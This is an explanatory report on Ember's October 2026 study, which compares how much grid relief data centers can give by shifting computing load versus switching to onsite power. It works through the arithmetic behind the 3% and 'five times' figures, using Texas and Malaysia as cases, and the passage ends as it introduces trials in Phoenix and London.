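# Onsite Power Versus Load Shifting at Data Centers: Ember's October 2026 Study of Grid Relief

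## Why do data centers strain power grids, and what could flexibility do?

When a grid runs short of power, a data center can help by delaying some computing or moving it elsewhere, or by continuing to compute on electricity from onsite generators or batteries. In Ember's study *Data centres for grids* (29 October 2026), Elisabeth Cremona estimates that only about 3% of the world's data center capacity could shift its load by 2030, and that switching to onsite power could give a strained grid nearly five times as much relief.

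Ember is a think tank that campaigns for clean electricity, which gives it a stake in the answer. It has little to gain by exaggerating what onsite power can do, because developers who build onsite power mostly choose gas, as the research firm BloombergNEF found in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Its stake is easier to see in its advice, which favors clean onsite generation. A clearer weakness is that Cremona had little information on how data centers actually run and took assumptions from earlier literature. Ember published an online calculator of load-shifting potential alongside the study.

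### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, and energy is power added up over time. Power is measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large power station, and a megawatt (MW) is a thousandth of a gigawatt. A site that draws 100 MW for three hours uses 300 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. National energy totals are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), and one TWh is a thousand gigawatt-hours.

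Grids store little energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Planners build enough plants and lines to meet peak demand, the highest draw in a period, and part of what they build stands idle for most of the year. A grid can therefore run short of power at its peak even if it has energy to spare at other times. The record peak on the main Texas grid is 85.5 GW, according to Columbia Gorge News. Few hours in a year come close to such a record, so a small cut in demand at the right time can replace a lot of equipment. The German think tank Agora Energiewende modeled data centers that cut back in 1.5% of the year's hours, about 130 hours, and found that this made 4 GW of power plants unnecessary.

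Data centers use a modest share of the world's electricity, but they strain grids because their demand is concentrated in certain places. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and expects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Data centers cluster, while electric cars spread across a country, as the agency pointed out in *Energy demand from AI*. Sites that answer users' requests also tend to be near communication hubs, where the grid is often already congested, according to Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*. Sites are also getting larger. A data center above 100 MW used to count as very large, but AI companies now plan single sites of up to 5 GW, about 6% of Texas's record electricity demand.

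### Capacity and utilization

Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the IEA. Cooling uses from 7% in the most efficient large sites to more than 30% in poorly run company sites, and storage and network equipment account for most of the rest. When the grid fails, batteries carry the load, followed by backup generators. This backup equipment rarely runs, but it can be substantial. Morstyn and colleagues report that the Uptime Institute, whose reliability tiers the industry uses, recommends 72 hours of backup power for its third tier and 96 hours for its fourth.

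A site's capacity is the most power its equipment is rated to draw, and its utilization is the share of that capacity it actually draws. BloombergNEF put worldwide data center capacity at 84 GW and consumption at 500 TWh in 2025, according to City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. At full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year, data centers would have used 736 TWh, so utilization was about 68%, for an average draw of 57 GW. The true utilization was probably a little higher, because capacity grew during the year and this calculation assumes all 84 GW was available from January.

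Much of the gap arises because, as the IEA notes, operators fill their halls with servers over time and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Dividing data center capacity by a grid's peak demand therefore overstates the data centers' share of the load at the peak. In its note to *Data centre capacity as a share of peak demand by selected country*, the IEA describes such ratios as an upper bound.

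Over a day, the load is close to flat. Demand from homes and offices climbs and falls, but a data center draws nearly as much at three in the morning as at six in the evening. It does not create the evening peak. It lifts the whole curve, peak included, and it does so on the worst day of the year as on any other. (Over seconds, AI sites are anything but flat: the IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity within one second. Those swings threaten the grid's stability, and operators use batteries to smooth them, but they have little to do with how much generation a region must build.)

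### Which work can wait

Whether an operator can lower that flat line depends on what the servers are doing. Cloud services rent storage, software and computing to customers over the internet. Company IT runs a firm's own systems, such as payroll and email. Training builds an AI model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity*, the press release for the study, puts cloud services, company IT and inference at about 87% of global capacity in 2030 and describes them as work that must respond instantly.

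Training is the obvious workload to pause. Training a leading model occupies more than 10,000 specialized chips for several months, according to Morstyn and colleagues, so a three-hour pause would be a short interruption. But inference uses most of AI's energy, and users will not wait until the evening peak is over for an answer.

*Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (Takci, Day and Qadrdan, 2025) instead separates interactive work, which someone is waiting for, from batch work, which can run at any time within an agreed window. Batch work includes training, backups and periodic data analysis, and cloud providers run plenty of backups and data analysis. So even if cloud services, company IT and inference fill 87% of capacity, less than 87% of the computing may be urgent. Much of the disagreement over the 3% estimate is about how much of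 the work in those categories can wait.

Load shifting means delaying such work or moving it to another site, so that a data center draws less power at a given time and place. Shifting in time is simpler because the job only has to wait. Shifting in space sends the job to a data center in another region. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, this suits tasks like offline data processing, which don't need to run at a particular time or place. The receiving site needs idle servers, and its grid must not be under stress at the same hour.

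Onsite power is generation or storage on the data center's side of the electricity meter. Gas engines, turbines, batteries and solar panels all qualify, but only dispatchable sources, which produce power on demand, can reliably supply it at six in the evening.

### One site in a three-hour emergency

A data center with a capacity of 100 MW and a utilization of 70% draws 70 MW. On a hot day, the grid operator might ask for help from five o'clock until eight.

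Suppose first that the site can relieve the grid only by postponing computing, and that pausing every job that can wait cuts its draw by 10 MW, to 60 MW. Some customers get their results late. After eight o'clock the site has 30 MWh of postponed work to catch up on, which it might do by drawing an extra 5 MW for six hours if it has the spare servers. The saving is smaller than the number of paused jobs would suggest, because idle machines still use electricity. In Takci and colleagues' model, equipment that draws 1,000 kW at full load draws 167 kW when idle.

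If the same site had 70 MW of gas engines, it could start them at five and draw nothing from the grid while computing continued as before. Batteries could do the same if they held 210 MWh, but with only 70 MWh they would be empty by six. Recharging them would also put some of the load back on the grid later in the night, much as postponed computing does. The engines avoid this rebound but burn fuel.

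In this example, onsite power gives seven times as much relief as load shifting, but that ratio depends entirely on the initial assumption that 10 MW of load can be shifted. A site devoted to training might be able to pause most of its load, which would nearly eliminate onsite power's advantage, while a site that only answers chatbot queries may have almost nothing to pause. Any ratio between the two methods therefore depends mostly on the shiftable share, the fraction of load that can wait or move.

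Data centers also have options between onsite power and load shifting. *Data centres and flexibility*, by the German research institute Öko-Institut, lists supporting equipment as a separate route to flexibility, alongside workloads and newly added assets. This equipment includes cooling systems and the batteries that bridge a power failure. Industry guidance allows server rooms to be 18 to 27 degrees Celsius, so an operator can turn the chillers down for a while and let the air warm.

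Takci and colleagues measure flexibility as a change from a site's normal draw, together with how long the site can sustain the change. By that measure, a data center that runs on its own generators all year has no flexibility, because it normally draws nothing from the grid and so has no draw to cut in an emergency. Keeping its whole load off the grid may still be worth more than flexibility.

### Two years to build, up to ten to connect

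The strain is urgent because grids grow more slowly than data centers. According to EcoPortal's *Ember advierte que la capacidad global de los centros de datos* (2026), which covers Cremona's study, a company can build a data center in 24 months, while conventional grid upgrades can take up to ten years.

Other sources support both numbers. According to the IEA, a data center takes two to three years to build, though some go up much faster. Morstyn and colleagues report that xAI built the first stage of its Colossus site in 112 days, using 15 gas turbines to provide 150 MW because the grid connection could supply only 8 MW. They also cite an IEA range of 5 to 15 years for new transmission lines and substations in the United States and Europe.

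A new site can connect without waiting for an upgrade where the existing lines have room, and typical waits are shorter than ten years. Morstyn and colleagues give an average of four years in Europe and seven to ten in older hubs, including the UK, Ireland and the Netherlands. For Virginia, where data centers use about a quarter of all electricity, they give four to seven. Kuneman (2026) also reports European queues as long as seven to ten years in *Easing data centre integration in Europe*, and Zhou puts the UK average at nine.

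The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Morstyn and colleagues and Zhou both took their European numbers from an earlier Ember report. The Virginia range comes from Bloomberg and is independent. The ten-year figure applies to the worst-placed hubs, but even the European average of four years is twice as long as it takes to construct the building.

Connection queues are weaker evidence of grid strain than waiting times, because not all of the requested capacity will be built. In July 2026 the British energy regulator, Ofgem, counted some 315 data center projects waiting for a connection, totaling about 73 GW. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that about 2 GW is connected today. In Texas, large users have requested more than 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centers, according to Columbia Gorge News. That total is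 about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. When Ohio Power, a utility, began to require financial commitments from large customers, its pipeline shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) offers a more cautious estimate, based on a location-by-location review of upcoming projects, that grid limits could delay around 20% of the data center capacity planned for construction by 2030.

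Flexibility could help developers connect data centers to the grid sooner. If a region's grid is short of capacity for only a few dozen or a few hundred hours a year, a site that agrees to use less power in those hours could connect before new lines are built. Under this arrangement, called a non-firm connection, the grid operator may curtail, or cut, the site's supply in conditions set out beforehand. The IEA recommends that grid operators explore such connections. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the energy-management company Emerald AI launched an alliance to promote flexible power use, as Stan reported in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (2026). Other companies plan to build their own gas plants rather than wait for the grid. It is hard to say yet how much time a flexible site would save, because most policies meant to speed up connections are too new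 to evaluate, according to BloombergNEF's review of policies in 17 markets.

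## What did Ember measure in the nine markets?

Cremona estimated how far load shifting could lower peak demand in nine electricity markets by 2030. In seven of them, the estimated reduction was less than 0.6%, according to Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*. Six of the nine markets are Texas, California, New York, Ireland, the UK and Germany. The other three are probably in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia appears to be one of them, because Ember's calculator uses data from the US, Europe and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.

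Ember's figures are calculations for a future year, not results from a trial in which data centers switched equipment off. The calculations start from data centers' share of each market's peak demand. That share rises from 19% now to 24% in 2030 in Ireland and from 2% to 25% in Malaysia, according to EcoPortal's coverage of the study.

| Market | Data centers' share of peak demand | Cut from load shifting in 2030 |
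|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2% now, 25% in 2030 | About 0.75% |
| Ireland | 19% now, 24% in 2030 | About 0.72% |
| Texas, California, New York, the UK, Germany and two others | Probably under 20% in 2030 | Probably under 0.6% |

The cuts for Malaysia and Ireland and the 20% ceiling for the other markets come from applying Ember's global 3% estimate to each market by hand.

### From a share of the peak to a cut in it

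The arithmetic needs only two numbers:

relief as a share of peak = data centers' share of peak × shiftable share

If data centers make up 25% of peak demand and can shift 3% of their load away from the peak, the peak falls by 25% × 3%, or 0.75%. In Ireland, where their share is 24%, the same shift would lower it by 0.72%.

With a shiftable share of 3%, a 0.6% cut corresponds to a data center share of 20%, so only markets with a data center share above 20% exceed Ember's 0.6% threshold. Ireland and Malaysia are both above 20%, so they are the most likely exceptions, though they don't exceed the threshold by much. If Ember had set the threshold at 0.8%, all nine markets would probably have fallen below it.

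The match is good but not conclusive, because 3% is a global average and the mix of work varies by market. The figure would drop to 0.6% in Ireland if the shiftable share there were 2.5%, and to the same level in Malaysia if the share were 2.4%.

Texas might also be an exception. Two giant campuses there could together shift about 0.55 GW, according to EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026). That is 0.4% of the peak that ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, projects for 2030. If the state's other data centers could shift about another 0.3 GW, Texas would reach 0.6% too.

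EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026) gives the 25% as data centers' share of peak demand worldwide, which cannot be right. The IEA expects data centers to use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and a constant load makes up a smaller share of peak demand than of annual use, because other demand rises at the peak. The figure more likely means that data centers reach about 25% in some of the most important markets, which is how EcoPortal put it a day later. For the world as a whole, the formula gives a cut of roughly 0.1%.

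### How the estimate is built

Ember's estimate starts from a forecast that capacity will at least double in most regions between 2025 and 2030, according to EcoPortal. Doubling BloombergNEF's 84 GW for 2025 gives about 170 GW, and 3% of that is 5 GW. Load shifting worldwide would then equal the capacity of the largest single site that AI companies now plan. Connection queues are inflated, so developers may build less than forecast. That would reduce the relief in gigawatts, but the share would stay at 3% if the mix of work didn't change.

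Peak demand in 2030 is a forecast too, and it can move the result a good deal. If 0.55 GW is 0.4% of the projected Texas peak, that peak must be around 140 GW, far above the record of 85.5 GW. Measured against the record, the same 0.55 GW would be a cut of 0.64%. (A peak that grew more slowly would probably also mean fewer data centers, so the two errors would partly cancel.)

Ember next divides capacity by type of work. It expects cloud services, company IT and inference to take up about 87% in 2030, leaving about 13% for training. The 13% is therefore a forecast of how AI companies will use their chips, although EcoPortal describes it as training's share of the industry today.

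Cremona's assumptions from the literature matter most in the next step, which sets the share of each type of work that can be shifted. If every training site could shut down completely for three hours and nothing else could, the shiftable share would be 13%. Ember's estimate is 3%, so it must treat most training capacity as unavailable too. The claim that 87% of capacity has to respond instantly therefore explains only part of the result.

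If all of the 3% came from training, about 23% of training capacity could shift, since 13% × 23% is 3%. The Texas campuses suggest a lower number, because 0.55 GW is only about 10% of their combined 5.6 GW capacity. If those campuses do only training, and Ember treated training elsewhere the same way, training would supply 1.3 points of the 3%. Other work would supply the remaining 1.7 points, which would require about 2% of the other 87% of capacity to be shiftable. Ember therefore probably assumed that between 10% and 23% of training capacity could shift.

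A training site might offer so little because it isn't drawing its full capacity when the emergency comes, some of its equipment has to stay on, or its operator is unwilling to stop. Ember calls the barrier structural, meaning that it follows from what data centers do. EcoPortal puts more weight on money, writing that most sites cannot interrupt their computing without devastating financial consequences. A high enough payment might persuade a company to pause a training run, though it wouldn't make chatbot users more willing to wait. To the extent that the barrier is financial, the shiftable share depends on what grids are willing to pay.

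### Utilization

The last input is utilization, because a site can only stop drawing power that it was already drawing. According to EcoPortal, Ember assumed usual utilization rates in its Texas case, but there is little agreement on what is usual.

MIT Sloan (2026) puts the utilization of data centers at about 80%, and global totals from BloombergNEF imply about 68%. *Data Centre Flex 101* (2026), published by the British renewable energy trade association REA, quotes mostly much lower figures from a report by ECA Insight. Data centers operate more than 80% of the time when training AI models but only about 40% when used for inference. The figure is about 50% for the very large sites behind mass internet services, and 20% to 35% for sites that several companies share. These figures measure time in operation rather than power drawn, but the two should rise and fall together.

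Training occupies 13% of data center capacity in Ember's split, but at these rates it would account for about a fifth of the power drawn. For every 100 units of total capacity, training at 80% utilization would draw 10.4 units of power, and the other work at 40% to 50% would draw 35 to 44. Average utilization would be around 50%. Pausing a given fraction of a training site's draw would give the grid about twice as much relief, per megawatt of capacity, as pausing the same fraction of an inference site's.

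In an emergency, a data center saves power mainly by cutting back its busy servers, because idle servers use little power. Spare capacity helps by giving postponed or relocated jobs somewhere to run. MIT Sloan describes the unused 20% of capacity as available to help the grid, and REA sees latent flexibility in the varied operating rates, but low utilization doesn't by itself mean that a data center can cut its power use.

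Utilization can also cause an error in the formula, because both terms have to use the same base. If data center capacity equals 25% of the peak, and 3% of that capacity can drop off the grid, the cut is 0.75% of the peak. If the 3% were instead a fraction of the power drawn, converting capacity to draw at 68% utilization would reduce the cut to 0.51%.

That would put both Ireland and Malaysia below 0.6% and leave no obvious explanation for Ember's two exceptions. The simple version fits better and matches Ember's description of the 3% as a share of capacity.

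### How firm is Malaysia's 25%?

Malaysia has the largest cut in the table because of a forecast of very fast growth. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the Malaysian government's outlook, which gives data centers a smaller share of power use in 2050 than Ember gives them in 2030. The energy ministry expects electricity demand of 22.5 GW in 2027 and 49.8 GW in 2050, with data centers' share rising from 11% to 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). The government's figure is a share of energy, and a flat load's share of peak demand would be even lower.

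At 11% of demand in 2027, data centers would draw about 2.5 GW. If total demand grows steadily between the ministry's two dates, it would be roughly 25 GW in 2030, and a quarter of that is a little over 6 GW. So if Ember's 25% refers to power drawn, data centers would have to draw two and a half times as much in 2030 as in 2027.

The numbers are easier to reconcile if the 25% refers to capacity. Sites with 6 GW of capacity, running at 50% to 68%, would draw 3 to 4 GW, a plausible increase from 2.5 GW. The 25% would then be an upper bound, like the IEA's capacity ratios, and data centers would account for perhaps 12% to 17% of Malaysia's actual peak. The cut from load shifting would still be 0.75% if the 3% is also a share of capacity.

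Malaysia's future data center capacity is uncertain. RMI, an American energy research group, puts new data center demand by 2030 at 1.1 to 7.7 GW, on a system whose peak is roughly 20 GW today. If data centers start at Ember's 2% share and other demand doesn't grow, they would account for 7% to 29% of the peak. Load shifting would then cut the peak by 0.2% to 0.9%. Malaysia would pass Ember's 0.6% line only if new demand exceeded about 4.5 GW, near the middle of RMI's range.

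The 2% starting point looks out of date. Data centers used a record 9.3% of Malaysia's power in the second week of August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Their share of peak demand would be somewhat lower, but not as low as 2%. Ember's "now" is therefore probably an earlier year, and some of the rise from 2% to 25% has already happened.

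Even with the full 25%, load shifting across Malaysia would provide only a little under 0.2 GW of relief (3% of 6 GW). That would roughly make up for one large data center, which typically draws 0.2 to 0.5 GW, according to EcoPortal.

### What happens when the assumptions double

Readers can vary Ember's assumptions in its calculator, but arithmetic by hand is enough to show the main effects. The shiftable share is a weighted average:

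shiftable share = (training's share of capacity × the part of training that can shift) + (other work's share of capacity × the part of other work that can shift)

Two plausible assumptions give 3%. Either 23% of training capacity can shift and nothing else can, or 10% of training capacity and about 2% of the rest can. The table applies both assumptions to a market where data centers make up 25% of the peak.

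| Change in assumptions | Cut in peak if only training shifts | Cut in peak if other work shifts a little too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Training doubles from 13% to 26% of capacity | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| The part of training that can shift doubles | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Both double | 3.0% | 1.7% |

Doubling one assumption about training thus raises the cut to between 1% and 1.5%. If the total shiftable share doubled to 6%, every market where data centers exceed 10% of the peak would reach Ember's 0.6% line, and the seven of nine markets now below it could easily become a minority. The count is sensitive to these assumptions, but the underlying message holds because a cut of 1.5% is still small.

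The estimate is even more sensitive to Ember's assumptions about ordinary work, because cloud services, company IT and inference make up 87% of the total. That work includes backups and periodic data analysis, and an error of a few points in how Ember treats it would matter more than a large error in the forecast for training. If another 3.4% of ordinary work could wait, the shiftable share would double without any change in training. If another 10% could wait, the share would roughly quadruple, to almost 12%, and the cut in a market like Malaysia would be nearly 3%.

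The percentage of data center load that can shift can rise even as the grid's peak grows. Suppose a grid has a peak of 20 GW, of which data centers draw 5 GW, and 3% of their load, 0.15 GW, can shift. Developers then double the amount of training by adding 0.65 GW of new sites, and 23% of the new load can shift. The available relief doubles to 0.3 GW, but the peak before any shifting rises by 0.65 GW. Even when every site shifts all the load it can, the grid has to meet a peak 0.5 GW higher than before.

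## Where does the figure of five times come from?

The figure comes from two planned data center campuses in Texas, Stargate Abilene and Comanche Circle, with a combined capacity of 5.6 GW. According to EcoPortal, shifting load would free about 0.55 GW there in a grid emergency, or 0.4% of the peak that ERCOT projects for 2030. Switching to onsite power would free up to 2.7 GW, or about 2% of that peak. Dividing 2.7 by 0.55 gives 4.9, or "almost five times".

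Ember does not appear to have calculated the ratio for its nine markets. Its press release gives the nine-market result for load shifting only, and its calculator also covers only load shifting. Headlines have nonetheless presented the Texas case as a general finding, as in *Behind-the-meter generation could deliver five times more grid relief* (2026).

EcoPortal also left Texas out of its headline, which gives the cut in peak demand from onsite power as 2%. Readers may then compare that 2% with the cut of less than 0.6% from load shifting in seven markets, even though the 2% covers two campuses and the 0.6% covers every data center in a market.

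### Working backward from the Texas numbers

Dividing 2.7 GW by 5.6 GW gives 48%. If onsite power can supply everything the campuses draw, their utilization is 48%. That is well below the global average of about 68%, but close to REA's 50% for very large sites. It would be surprisingly low for campuses that only train models, since REA puts training above 80%. Ember may have assumed a mix of training and inference, since a campus with a fifth of its capacity in training at 80% and the rest in inference at 40% would average 48%.

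Dividing 0.55 GW by 2.7 GW gives a shiftable share of about 20%. As a share of capacity, the shiftable load is 10%, which is still far above Ember's global figure of 3%, presumably because AI campuses do more training than the average data center.

Agora Energiewende also arrives at 20% in a scenario where operators use every kind of flexibility they have, but its figure is a share of the electricity data centers use over a year. A site could reach it by moving a lot of work on some days and none on others, so the figure is a poor guide to how much load sites could cut in a single emergency.

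The Texas numbers also fit a second reading, which gives the same ratio of five. At 80% utilization the campuses would draw 4.5 GW, and onsite power covering 60% of that load would provide the 2.7 GW of relief. The shiftable share would then be 12%. EcoPortal describes the campuses disconnecting from the public grid and running without interruption, which favors full coverage.

The percentages of the peak are less certain, because they depend on ERCOT's forecast for 2030, which works out at around 140 GW. In August 2026 Utility Dive reported a forecast of 120 GW from the energy consultancy Ascend Analytics, which expects turbine shortages and connection delays to hold back the power plants that large new users would need. Against 120 GW, load shifting would cut the peak by 0.46% and onsite power by 2.3%. Even the lower forecast is more than 30% above the unofficial demand record that Texas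 set on 22 July 2026, which broke the 2023 record of 85.5 GW.

### What sets the ratio

The comparison reduces to three lines:

relief from onsite power = load × share of load that onsite power can carry

relief from load shifting = load × shiftable share

ratio = share of load that onsite power can carry ÷ shiftable share

The load cancels out of the ratio, so the size of the campuses, their utilization and ERCOT's forecast don't affect it, provided that both shares refer to the power actually drawn. The ratio then depends on only two assumptions, and changing either one changes it substantially.

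| Share of load that onsite power can carry | Shiftable share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10 |
| 100% | 20% | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 |

The row with 100% and 20% is the Texas case. The 50% comes from REA's statement that modern data centers can readily flex around half of their load. But REA counts onsite generators and batteries as part of that flexibility, so some of the 50% may be onsite power rather than load shifting. If so, the true ratio would be higher than 2.

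The 60% is an assumption in the MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026), which modeled data centers that can delay that share of their work by up to 12 hours. The center found large savings for the power system at that level but did not test whether real sites could reach it.

Lowering the shiftable share from 20% to 10% raises the ratio from 5 to 10, while lowering it from 60% to 50% raises the ratio only from 1.7 to 2. An error of a few points in the share therefore matters most for data centers that can shift little of their work, and Ember places most of the industry in that group.

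The other assumption is how much load onsite power can carry, and it should count only equipment at the site. If a company pays for a power plant in another county, the plant adds to the region's supply, but its electricity still has to reach the data center over the public grid. The MIT Climate Policy Center warns that generation built away from the data center puts extra strain on transmission and distribution lines.

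### Why the ratio isn't larger still

Ember's 3% figure for load shifting would give a ratio much higher than five. If data centers could shift 3% of their load, and every site had enough onsite power to leave the grid, onsite power would provide about 33 times as much relief as load shifting. But Ember's 3% is a share of capacity. At an average utilization of 50%, it equals 6% of the power drawn, and the ratio falls to about 17.

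Generators at those sites would do no more for the grid than generators in Texas. The ratio would be higher only because those sites would shift so little load.

No real fleet of data centers is close to 17, because most sites cannot supply their whole load onsite to relieve the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues wrote in *US Grid Constraints* (June 2026) that the grid still serves most US data center load. A company with a good grid connection has little reason to pay for a second full supply. It will usually keep backup generators for blackouts, but it can run them to help the grid only if its permits and fuel allow.

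If a fleet can shift 6% of its load, onsite power would have to carry 30% of the total load to give a ratio of five. If onsite power could carry only 6%, the two measures would be equal.

Developers are now building more onsite power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. In Texas, ERCOT may have to connect as much as 188 GW of large new loads by 2030, according to S&P Global. Many developers there plan to build their own gas plants, as The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) describes.

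Those plants won't necessarily provide relief in an emergency. In Ember's comparison, the campuses switch temporarily to onsite power, so they must normally draw from the grid. If a 70 MW site runs 40 MW of its own gas engines every day, those engines can't free any more grid capacity in an emergency. A careful planner would already have left the 40 MW out of the forecast peak, so treating it as emergency relief would count it twice.

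### What the two campuses plan to build

Comanche Circle seems to be the larger of the two. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists it at 3.2 GW and expects it to open in 2028. DC Byte's *Comanche Circle* gives the same total, with 600 MW in six buildings followed by 2,600 MW in another 26. If Ember used that figure, Abilene accounts for the other 2.4 GW of the 5.6 GW, which is twice the 1.2 GW project that the campus's developer, Lancium, is building first. At 48% utilization, Comanche Circle would draw about 1.5 GW and Abilene about 1.2 GW.

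The real estate firm Sailfish announced Comanche Circle in January 2025. According to Oladimeji's *Sailfish plans multi-gigawatt data center park outside DFW, Texas* (Data Center Dynamics, 2025), it planned nine campuses totaling 5 GW, supplied partly by onsite gas and partly by the grid, if it found enough money and customers. The article also reports that Sailfish promised up to 600 MW of onsite capacity within 24 months, which would carry about 40% of the 1.5 GW. DC Byte adds that Sailfish plans small nuclear reactors and solar panels on the site. The reactors are unlikely to be ready by 2030, and the panels would contribute little in an evening emergency.

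Even the gas power is uncertain. The power company NRG had proposed a gas plant at the north end of the site but withdrew its air permit application in June 2026, according to *Sailfish*, from the data center directory Baxtel. In October, the month Ember's study came out, Hood County denied an appeal that Sailfish had made over its own permit applications. Baxtel now marks the first phase "In Doubt".

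Abilene is a firmer project, but its onsite supply is unclear. The campus relies partly on gas generators, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid*. If those generators run every day, they raise the same baseline problem as the gas engines in the example above. In May 2025, Lancium showed a project map with a 1,000 MW battery that would store 4,000 MWh, enough for four hours at full power. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* found few details about the battery or about reported plans for more backup turbines.

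If Sailfish installs its 600 MW, Lancium builds the battery, and both are free to respond in an emergency, they would together supply 1.6 GW, about 60% of the 2.7 GW in Ember's comparison. The ratio of onsite power to load shifting would then be 2.9, or only 1.1 without the battery. Abilene's gas generators would raise both ratios, but they would have to supply another 1.1 GW to bring the total with the battery to 2.7 GW.

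If Sailfish never builds Comanche Circle, the ratio could still be five at Abilene, because the size of the load cancels out, but the relief would be smaller. At Abilene alone, load shifting would free about 0.24 GW, or 0.2% of ERCOT's projected peak, and full onsite power would free about 1.2 GW, or 0.8%.

The 2.7 GW is therefore best read as what these campuses could do if their developers equipped them fully, not as a forecast. The campuses are also far from typical, since their planned 5.6 GW equals half the data center capacity Baxtel counts as online in Texas today.

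### Using both

Ember concludes that load shifting and onsite generation work best together, but the amounts of relief don't simply add up. A campus that can run entirely on its own generation can't reduce its grid demand further by pausing jobs. The most the Texas campuses could free with both measures is therefore their whole load of 2.7 GW, rather than the combined total of 3.25 GW.

What load shifting can do is reduce the amount of equipment a site has to buy:

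onsite capacity needed = relief wanted − load shifted

A site that draws 70 MW and can shift 20% of its load can cut 14 MW by pausing work. How much that saves depends on how large a cut the grid operator wants.

| Relief wanted | Onsite power needed alone | Onsite power needed with load shifting | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW (the whole load) | 70 MW | 56 MW | 20% |
| 35 MW | 35 MW | 21 MW | 40% |
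| 20 MW | 20 MW | 6 MW | 70% |

Load shifting saves the most equipment when the grid operator asks for a partial cut. If the operator asked for only 14 MW of relief, the site could provide it without any onsite power. If the site could shift only 6% of its load, or 4.2 MW, it would need almost 66 MW of onsite power to leave the grid and almost 16 MW to provide 20 MW of relief.

Pausing work reduces both the power and the energy that batteries must supply. Pausing 14 MW of work during a three-hour emergency would cut the storage needed from 210 MWh to 168 MWh. The rebound on the grid would be about the same, because the 42 MWh of postponed computing would replace 42 MWh of recharging.

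At Abilene, a small shift in load could determine whether a battery can power the campus. The campus draws 1.16 GW, slightly more than a 1 GW battery can supply, however much energy it holds. If the campus paused 20% of its load, the remaining 0.93 GW would fall within the battery's limit, and 4,000 MWh would last a little over four hours. The campus could then leave the grid completely during a three-hour emergency without burning any gas.

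The Texas campuses as a whole would gain in the same way. Sailfish's promised capacity and Lancium's battery total 1.6 GW, which could take about 60% of the campuses' load off the grid. Also shifting 0.55 GW of load would raise the relief to 2.15 GW, or 80%. The two kinds of relief add up here because the onsite power can't cover the full load.

Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* notes that flexibility varies even among users on the same campus, and suggests that modest load shifting may work best with batteries, partly because of split incentives. A campus owner may want to cut its grid draw to get a faster connection, while the tenants who run the servers get nothing for pausing their work. With a battery, the owner can deliver most of the promised cut itself and pay only the tenants who are willing to wait.

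## How much computing can be moved away from the peak?

In trials, AI clusters have cut their power use by 25% for three hours without breaking any promise to users. A record of real work at the Chinese company Alibaba suggests that a grid operator could have relied on the company's AI fleet for a four-hour cut of only about 4%. Most of the gap exists because the trial organizers decided which jobs could slow down, while the 4% counts only jobs that Alibaba already treats as low priority.

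### Ways to cut the load

The fastest method is to cap the power of each chip. A capped chip runs at a lower voltage and speed, so its job continues but takes longer. In a test that Zhou presented, software kept 50 chips close to a requested power level by resetting their caps every half second. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, found that chips rated at 400 watts slowed only a little when capped near that level and more under lower caps. Training a model from scratch slowed more than inference or fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task.

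Pausing a training job saves more power per chip. The job first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which it can resume. If it has to stop without saving, it later repeats all the work since the last checkpoint. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) assumes hourly checkpoints, so each pause loses half an hour of computing on average. A job paused for four hours therefore needs four and a half hours to catch up. Paused chips also still draw some power. Li estimates that Alibaba's low-priority jobs used 6 MW and that pausing them all would have saved only 3.6 MW.

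Operators can also delay batch jobs that haven't started. This frees power only as running jobs finish, so it works best when the grid operator gives some notice.

A company with sites in several regions can also answer requests from a different region. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) tried this between Virginia and Illinois.

| Method | Response time | How long it can last | Effect on users |
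|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chips | Seconds | Hours | Jobs run more slowly |
| Pausing training | Seconds to minutes, depending on how long saving takes | Hours, or until a deadline | The model is ready later |
| Delaying batch jobs | Minutes to hours | Until the job's deadline | Results arrive later |
| Moving requests to another region | 15 minutes in the Virginia test | Three hours in the Virginia test | Answers started about 0.03 seconds later |

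### The trials in Phoenix and London

Emerald AI, an American startup, makes software called Conductor that chooses among these methods when a grid operator asks for a cut. Its staff ran both main trials and wrote most of the reports on them, but outside utilities set the targets.

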